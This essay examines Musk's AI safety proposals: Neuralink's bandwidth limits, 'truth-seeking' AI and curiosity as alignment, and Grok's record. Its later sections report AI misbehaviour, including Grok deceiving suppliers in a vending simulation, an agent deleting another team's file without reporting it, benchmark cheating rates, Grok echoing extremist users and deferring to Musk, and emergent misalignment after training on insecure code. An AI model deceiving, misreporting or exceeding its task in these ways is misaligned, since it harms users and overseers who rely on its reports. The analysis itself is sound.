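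Jiang also distinguishes what a machine can decode from what a person means to say. An implant might detect a word that someone considered and rejected, or a preference they would never admit to. An AI with access to such signals could learn a great deal about its user quickly, but the user would not have chosen to send them, and confirming each one would slow the exchange down again. Fast mind-reading might therefore help an AI predict what people want, but it would not obviously strengthen their will.

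The uncertainty in Zheng and Meister's estimate matters less because Musk's forecast is so far above it. If their estimate is too low by a factor of ten, 100 bits per second is possible, but a megabit per second requires it to be too low by a factor of 100,000.

Neuralink's own engineers expected far less than a megabit per second, at least for moving a cursor. The company measures control with a game called Webgrid, in which the player clicks whichever cell of a grid lights up. On a grid of 35 by 35 cells, each correct click counts for about 10.3 bits. Bliss Chapman, who leads Neuralink's interface software, holds the staff record with an ordinary mouse at 17 bits per second, or about 100 correct clicks a minute. Chapman guessed that the limit was between 20 and 40 bits per second.

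Chapman also said that control improves roughly with the logarithm of the number of channels, so each tenfold increase adds about the same amount. For example, if the first thousand channels gave 8.5 bits per second, a million would give only about 17. Chapman did not know whether this relationship would hold beyond the present 1,024 channels. Extra channels could also let a user make more kinds of movement, such as separate clicks for each finger. Even so, none of Neuralink's measurements suggested that the device would reach a megabit per second.

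### What the first patients have shown

Noland Arbaugh, who is paralyzed from the neck down, received the first implant in January 2024. About four weeks later, the team found that many of the threads had pulled out of the brain. Arbaugh had noticed the cursor getting worse, and the electrical readings confirmed the cause. Seo said that the brain had moved more than the company expected from its work on animals. Musk said that 10% to 15% of the electrodes were still working.

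Arbaugh asked whether surgeons could put in a new implant, and for a while he did not know if the old one would work properly again. The team restored it with a software update sent over the air. Until then the implant had detected individual spikes. The update made it also measure the overall signal strength in the frequency band where spikes occur, which picks up groups of neurons near each electrode. This measurement is less precise, but it was useful even from electrodes that had shifted. Chapman recalled that on the first day Arbaugh was back to three or four bits per second.

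Arbaugh's best score was 7.5 before the update and 8.5 by the time of the interview. The previous record for a person using a brain-computer interface was 4.6. Arbaugh's two scores are not strictly comparable, because the 7.5 came from a harder version of the game with left and right clicks. After the threads moved, Arbaugh had to click by holding the cursor still for 0.3 seconds, and lost some chess games to accidental clicks. Still, Arbaugh reached 8.5 with a small fraction of the electrodes, which suggests that the number of electrodes was not the main limit at that stage.

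Webgrid scores also overstate how much a person can say. At 8.5 bits per second, a player makes about 50 correct clicks a minute. If each click picked one letter on a screen keyboard, the player would produce less than one bit of English per second by Zheng and Meister's measure, although larger keys and word prediction would help. Scores from different tests are hard to compare. *Comparison of Point-and-Click Performance Between the Brainfingers BCI and the Mouse*, a 2026 study, measured less than 0.5 bits per second for the Brainfingers interface and about five or six for a mouse, while Seo put the typical Neuralink employee at about 10 on Webgrid.

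The medical benefit does not depend on setting records in bits per second, which don't measure the independence an implant can give. Muscle spasms make eye trackers and mouth-held sticks impractical for Arbaugh, but with the implant he could read manga and play games all night without a relative staying up to help. Chapman gave the example of texting a friend without involving one's mother. Zheng and Meister doubt that most paralyzed people need an implant, since they can speak and a computer can take dictation, but this overlooks much of what Arbaugh got from his.

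The trial grew more slowly than Musk had hoped. He wanted ten patients by the end of 2024, but Neuralink had three. It reached 12 by September 2025 and 21 by January 2026. The hardware was also delayed. Seo had hoped for at least 3,000 channels by the end of 2024 and 16,000 a year later, but in June 2025 the company was planning 3,000 for 2026.

In 2019 Musk said that Neuralink would "at first" solve many brain diseases, and he named autism, schizophrenia and memory loss. He also hoped to restore movement after spinal injuries. Neuralink's results have come in this area, though so far patients have gained control of computers but not of their own limbs. By 2024 he was putting damage to the brain and spinal cord first, with schizophrenia and memory further off. That order makes more sense, because a patient with a spinal injury has a working motor cortex and a broken connection that the implant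 can bypass. Autism and schizophrenia involve no single broken connection, and Neuralink has reported no human results for either, or for memory loss.

We learn little from this about merging with AI. Arbaugh's implant replaces a means of control that most people already have, and in 2024 it was slower than a typical employee using a mouse. Musk forecast that someone with a Neuralink would beat a professional gamer within a year or two, thanks to faster reactions. Neuralink does not appear to have announced such a win by August 2026, when the two years ran out. A win would be impressive, but bypassing the nerves and muscles between brain and hand can save a fraction of a second without increasing what a person can express. Evidence for Musk's argument would be a user who communicates far faster than any able-bodied person, and then some sign that an AI does what that user wants because of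 that speed.

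## Truth-seeking AI as a route to safety

Besides regulating AI and merging humans with it, Musk has proposed making AI safe by building it to seek the truth. The idea began as an argument for having more minds and was unrelated to safety. In the December 2021 episode of the Lex Fridman Podcast, he praised "silicon consciousness" because, he said, more consciousness helps us learn what to ask about the universe. He took this from Douglas Adams's comic novel *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy*, in which a computer gives the answer to everything as 42 but nobody knows the question.

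Musk linked truth-seeking to safety in April 2023, when he told the Fox News host Tucker Carlson that he would build a "TruthGPT". He argued that an AI that wants to understand humanity is less likely to destroy it (Fortune, 2023). In July he launched xAI with the mission of understanding the universe. According to a machine-made transcript on Readwise, he said at the launch that nothing should count as AGI until it had solved a fundamental question, and asked where the solution to the Riemann hypothesis was. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the rival laboratory Anthropic, released a proof found with the company's AI, Claude. The next day, the community behind Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof, certified it as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). A lab evidently doesn't need xAI's mission to make discoveries of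 that size, so the case for the mission depends mostly on whether it makes AI safer.

In the November 2023 episode of the Lex Fridman Podcast, Musk complained that other chatbots hallucinate most on the important, difficult questions. He wanted to trace Grok's answers back to physics and minimize how often it was "confidently wrong". In August 2024 he focused on lying rather than error. He said that whatever AI wins should be "a maximum truth seeking AI that is not forced to lie", whether for political correctness or any other reason. Musk Wiki's *Lex Fridman #438 (2024)* copies the quoted wording from the official transcript.

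### Page, OpenAI and the lawsuit

Musk told Fridman in 2023 that he entered the AI race because of Google co-founder Larry Page, a friend at whose house he had stayed. He said that Page did not care about AI safety, at least at the time, and had called Musk a "speciesist" for siding with humans. Google had bought the AI laboratory DeepMind and, by Musk's estimate, employed about two thirds of the world's AI researchers. The physicist Max Tegmark, who watched the two men argue at a party, also recalled the remark in his 2017 book *Life 3.0*, which supports Musk's account.

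OpenAI, founded in 2015, was meant as a counterweight. Musk said the friendship ended because he recruited Ilya Sutskever, a leading researcher at Google. Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, fought to keep Sutskever, who changed his mind several times before joining OpenAI. Musk said he had provided all the early funding, over $40 million, and that the "open" in the name was supposed to mean open source. He objected that OpenAI had since become "closed source for maximum profit".

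OpenAI replied in March 2024, days after Musk sued it. It said he had given less than $45 million and other donors more than $90 million. By its account, Musk agreed in 2017 that OpenAI needed a for-profit arm, but he wanted majority ownership and control. It also published a January 2016 email in which Sutskever wrote that OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to building AI, and that it was fine not to share the science. Musk answered "Yup". This seems inconsistent with what he told Fridman about the name. His claim about the money also looks doubtful, since in January 2026 his own expert put his contribution at about $38 million, or 60% of the early funding.

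Musk dropped his first lawsuit against OpenAI in June 2024 and filed another in federal court that August. In May 2026 a jury in Oakland, California, found that he had sued too late, so the verdict did not settle whether OpenAI betrayed its founding promises.

The record of Musk's company xAI on openness is mixed. Musk told Fridman that he generally favored releasing models, perhaps after a delay of about six months. xAI released Grok 1 in March 2024, four months after launch, but took about a year to release Grok 2. By then Grok 3 was already six months old, and Musk said its release was about six months away. He had also told Fridman that such releases reveal little, because a trained model is a giant file of numbers and most of the software work is in choosing good data. xAI released the numbers but not the training data, so outsiders cannot check what the company taught Grok to treat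 as true.

### What "truth-seeking" covers

Musk uses "truth-seeking" to cover several properties, and a model can have some of them without the others. A model is truthful if what it says is true, and honest if it says what it believes, so far as a model has beliefs. It is calibrated if its confidence matches its success rate, so that about 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence are right. Truth-seeking in the strict sense is the activity of looking for evidence, including evidence against one's current view, and revising the answer in response.

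Accuracy, honesty and calibration are different properties, so evidence that Grok has one is not evidence that it has the others. A model trained on an outdated textbook can be honest but wrong, for example, and a well-informed model can lie. Musk was asking for calibration when he said he wanted an AI that is rarely "confidently wrong", whereas in 2024 he demanded honesty.

### Would forced lies make an AI dangerous?

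Musk's first example in 2024 was Google's chatbot Gemini, which had drawn America's Founding Fathers as a diverse group and had said that one should not misgender someone even to prevent a nuclear war. According to Musk Wiki's *AI existential risk*, he imagined that an all-powerful AI with such rules might eliminate whoever fails its diversity quota, or wipe out humanity because a world without people has no misgendering. He also cited HAL 9000, the ship's computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, which had orders to take the astronauts to a mysterious monolith and to keep them from knowing about it. On Musk's reading, HAL decided to satisfy both orders by delivering the astronauts dead.

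Of these examples, only the picture of the Founding Fathers is factually false, and the disasters come from bad goals. HAL knew where the ship was going and why. An AI that ranks misgendering above nuclear war may understand both well, and one that enforces a quota could know history in detail. Correcting their facts would not make any of the three less dangerous.

Better evidence supports a narrower version of the argument, that teaching an AI to deceive people in one area spoils its behavior in others. In 2025 Betley and colleagues trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on examples of an assistant giving users insecure computer code without warning them. Asked about unrelated subjects, the model sometimes said that AI should enslave humans. This did not happen when the users in the training examples had asked for insecure code, for instance to teach a class. The code was equally bad in both cases, so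 the harm apparently came from the model learning to secretly act against the user. Musk's worry about small, well-meant lies is therefore reasonable, but it applies equally to lies that suit him.

### Would a curious AI keep us?

At xAI's launch Musk made a second argument, which he does not appear to have repeated to Fridman. He thought a superintelligence would keep people around because "humanity is much more interesting than not humanity". He said he was a great fan of Mars, but that it was much less interesting than Earth with humans on it. He preferred curiosity to a programmed morality because someone would have to choose whose morality to program, and because an AI might reverse it. He called the reversal the Waluigi problem, after Luigi's villainous counterpart in Nintendo's games.

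The blogger Scott Alexander answered within days in Astral Codex Ten's *Contra The xAI Alignment Plan* (2023). He wrote that many scientists are curious about fruit flies, and that the flies usually come to harm as a result. He added that a curious AI might keep half of humanity miserable as a control group. It might also learn what it wanted to know about human happiness and move on, or decide that simulated people take fewer resources to study than real ones.

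Musk compares humanity with bare rock and finds humanity far more interesting. But a superintelligence could do many other things with the same matter and energy, and for his argument to hold, people would have to be more interesting than all of them. *More on Some of the Plans We Critiqued in the Book*, from the website for Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book on superintelligence, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, makes the similar point that happy, free humans are not an especially efficient way to produce truth.

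The AI's reason for wanting knowledge also matters. The online post *maximal curiousity is not useful* contrasts the usual reason for wanting truth, that it helps us predict things and get what we want, with a child's love of dinosaurs. An AI with only the usual reason could dispose of people once it no longer needed to study them. Musk's argument requires something more like the child's interest, which can also fade.

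Alexander also doubted that anyone could build a maximally curious AI. Developers reward behavior, and very different goals can produce the same behavior during training. If an AI is rewarded for exploring jungles and icy moons, its actual goal might be to know the position of every atom in the solar system. Once powerful enough, it might destroy the solar system because an empty one is easier to know completely. He wrote that this problem is no worse for xAI than for any other laboratory, but that some features of Musk's plan would make it harder to solve in practice. Developers can practice on AIs that follow orders before a superintelligence arrives, because such AIs are already useful for office work. He did not see how a maximally curious AI would help with that work. He also speculated that the goals closest to benign curiosity are unusually harmful to whatever the AI is curious about.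 He preferred to train an AI to follow orders, because its owner could then order it to be curious and tell it to stop if it started dissecting people.

According to the Chinook Observer's *Elon Musk reveals his greatest fear about artificial intelligence*, the AI researcher Sasha Luccioni objected that models can't be curious because they are not sentient. This objection is weaker, because a program can seek out new information without feeling anything, and only the seeking matters for safety.

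Later evidence supports Musk more on the Waluigi problem. Alexander saw little sign of it in 2023, but the model that Betley and colleagues trained on insecure code looks rather like a helpful assistant turned into its opposite. But Alexander's other reply still holds. If values can flip, so can curiosity, which would produce an AI that prefers boring moon dust to interesting people.

Musk has also given a reason to reject the advice to start with obedience. In February 2026 he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that he did not expect humans to stay in control of something vastly more intelligent than they are, and that they should give it the right values. If he is right, it matters even more to know which values an AI has actually acquired, and Alexander said nobody knows how to check that.

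### When Grok and its owner disagree

Toward the end of the 2023 episode, Fridman asked Grok, in its "fun mode", what Musk had been wrong about. Grok called him a man "wrong about more things than a wrong-a-meter in a wrong factory" and listed examples. Musk laughed, accepted the criticism of his self-driving forecasts and disputed two other examples.

One was his 2018 tweet that he had "funding secured" to take Tesla private. Musk said he did have the funding, and that a San Francisco jury had unanimously found in his favor. The jury did clear him of liability to investors in 2023, but the verdict does not show that the funding was secured, because Judge Edward Chen had already ruled the tweet untrue and told the jurors to assume so.

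The other was his "pedo guy" insult to a British caver, Vernon Unsworth, during the 2018 rescue of a boys' football team from a cave in Thailand. Grok said that Musk had paid a settlement. Musk correctly pointed out that this was false, because Unsworth sued and lost. But Musk also said that Unsworth was not part of the rescue team. Although Unsworth was not one of the divers, he knew the cave well, advised the rescuers and helped bring in the British divers who found the boys.

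Musk said that Grok was "taking too much from the conventional media". That doesn't explain the invented settlement well, since newspapers around the world had reported his court victory. The settlement looks more like an ordinary hallucination. His remedy was to train Grok on the legal decisions themselves, asking, "What did the judge actually write?" This is a good remedy, although the ruling Grok would have learned from in the Tesla case went against him.

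Grok and Musk were each partly right and partly wrong here, and neither could settle the matter. A few minutes earlier, Musk had described a better arrangement, X's Community Notes, which add context to misleading posts. A note appears only when people who have usually disagreed with each other agree on it. The code and data are public, and Musk said he could not change a note even if somebody put a gun to his head. Grok has no such protection from its owner. In June 2025, after Grok told a user that right-wing political violence had been more frequent and deadly than left-wing violence since 2016, Musk called the answer "objectively false" and said Grok was "parroting legacy media" and that he was working on it.

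### Grok's record in 2025 and 2026

Many of Grok's problems in 2025 involved its system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation. In February, users found that xAI had told Grok 3 to ignore sources saying that Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. Igor Babuschkin, an xAI co-founder, said an employee had made the change without approval. The company removed it. On 14 May, Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in replies about baseball and other unrelated subjects. xAI said someone had made an unauthorized change directing Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. The company then began publishing Grok's system prompts.

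These incidents show that a line or two of text can override what Grok learned in training, though they reveal little about what it learned. They also show that people inside Musk's own company can force an AI to say false things, a danger he warns about.

In July Grok praised Hitler and posted other attacks on Jews. xAI blamed an update, live for 16 hours, that had restored old instructions. The instructions were to be blunt, not to fear offending politically correct people, and to match the tone of the post Grok was answering. xAI said this last instruction led Grok to repeat users' extremist views. If that is right, the posts came more from pandering to users than from any hidden conviction. It was still a failure of truth-seeking, because a model that echoes its users is not checking whether what they say is true. The incident also shows that allowing a model to offend people does not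 make it more accurate.

The same week, users noticed that Grok 4 sometimes searched X for Musk's opinions before answering a controversial question, such as which side it supported in the war in Gaza. According to xAI, the model reasoned that an AI has no opinions of its own and so looked for what the company or Musk had said. xAI told it to rely on independent analysis instead. Users could see the searches, so the behavior is better evidence of deference than of dishonesty. Deference may be the worse fault on controversial questions, because an honest report of Musk's view doesn't help users when Musk is wrong.

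That November, Grok told users that Musk was fitter than the basketball player LeBron James, which Musk attributed to "adversarial prompting". Around the new year, it produced sexualized images of real women and of children at users' request. Truthfulness had no bearing on these images, because a model can do serious harm without asserting anything false.

xAI's safety framework of August 2025 sets a limit for dishonesty, using a test called MASK that Ren and colleagues published that year. The test first asks a model neutral questions to find out what it believes, then puts it under pressure to say something else. xAI's limit was that a model should lie in fewer than half of the cases, and Grok 4 lied in 43%. Other companies' models also lied often when Ren and colleagues tested them, but the limit is lenient for a company whose founder says that no AI should be made to lie for any reason.

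Grok does better on Musk's 2023 goal of not being confidently wrong. The testing firm Artificial Analysis asks models difficult factual questions and lets them decline to answer. *Grok 4.7 Agents Score 46.3% Coding, 19.6% Legal Success* (Cross, 2026) reports that Grok 4.7 answered 47% correctly and had a "hallucination rate" of 29%. That rate is the share of the remaining questions that a model answers wrongly instead of declining. Out of 100 questions, then, Grok got about 15 wrong and declined about 38. In the firm's tests that fall, the rate was 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, but 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon.

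Knowing the facts did not make Grok honest in business. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) describes a simulation in which a model gets $500, a vending machine and a year to make as much money as it can. Grok 4.7 made $10,537 on average. When suppliers sent goods twice by mistake, it followed a written policy of hiding this from them, which it could do only because it had noticed the duplicates. The models from OpenAI and Anthropic also deceived their suppliers, so the problem is not unique to xAI.

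In December 2026 the security startup Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which includes a 25-scenario test of how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks. In one example from *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026), an agent told to free up space in shared file storage deleted a large file that another team was still using and did not report it. *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (InternetUA, 2026) reports that Grok 4.7 cheated in 50.9% of runs, the second-worst result, after Gemini 3.8 Flash. It also mentions Anthropic research in which models that learned to cheat during training went on to more serious misbehavior.

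A cheating rate doesn't directly measure whether a model's factual answers are true. GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest cheating rate, at 0.8% of runs, but when it didn't know the answer to one of Artificial Analysis's questions, it guessed wrongly about twice as often as Grok. If Musk's theory were right, one would expect the model that is better at admitting ignorance to behave better. Grok was better at admitting ignorance but cheated more, though two models are too few to refute the theory.
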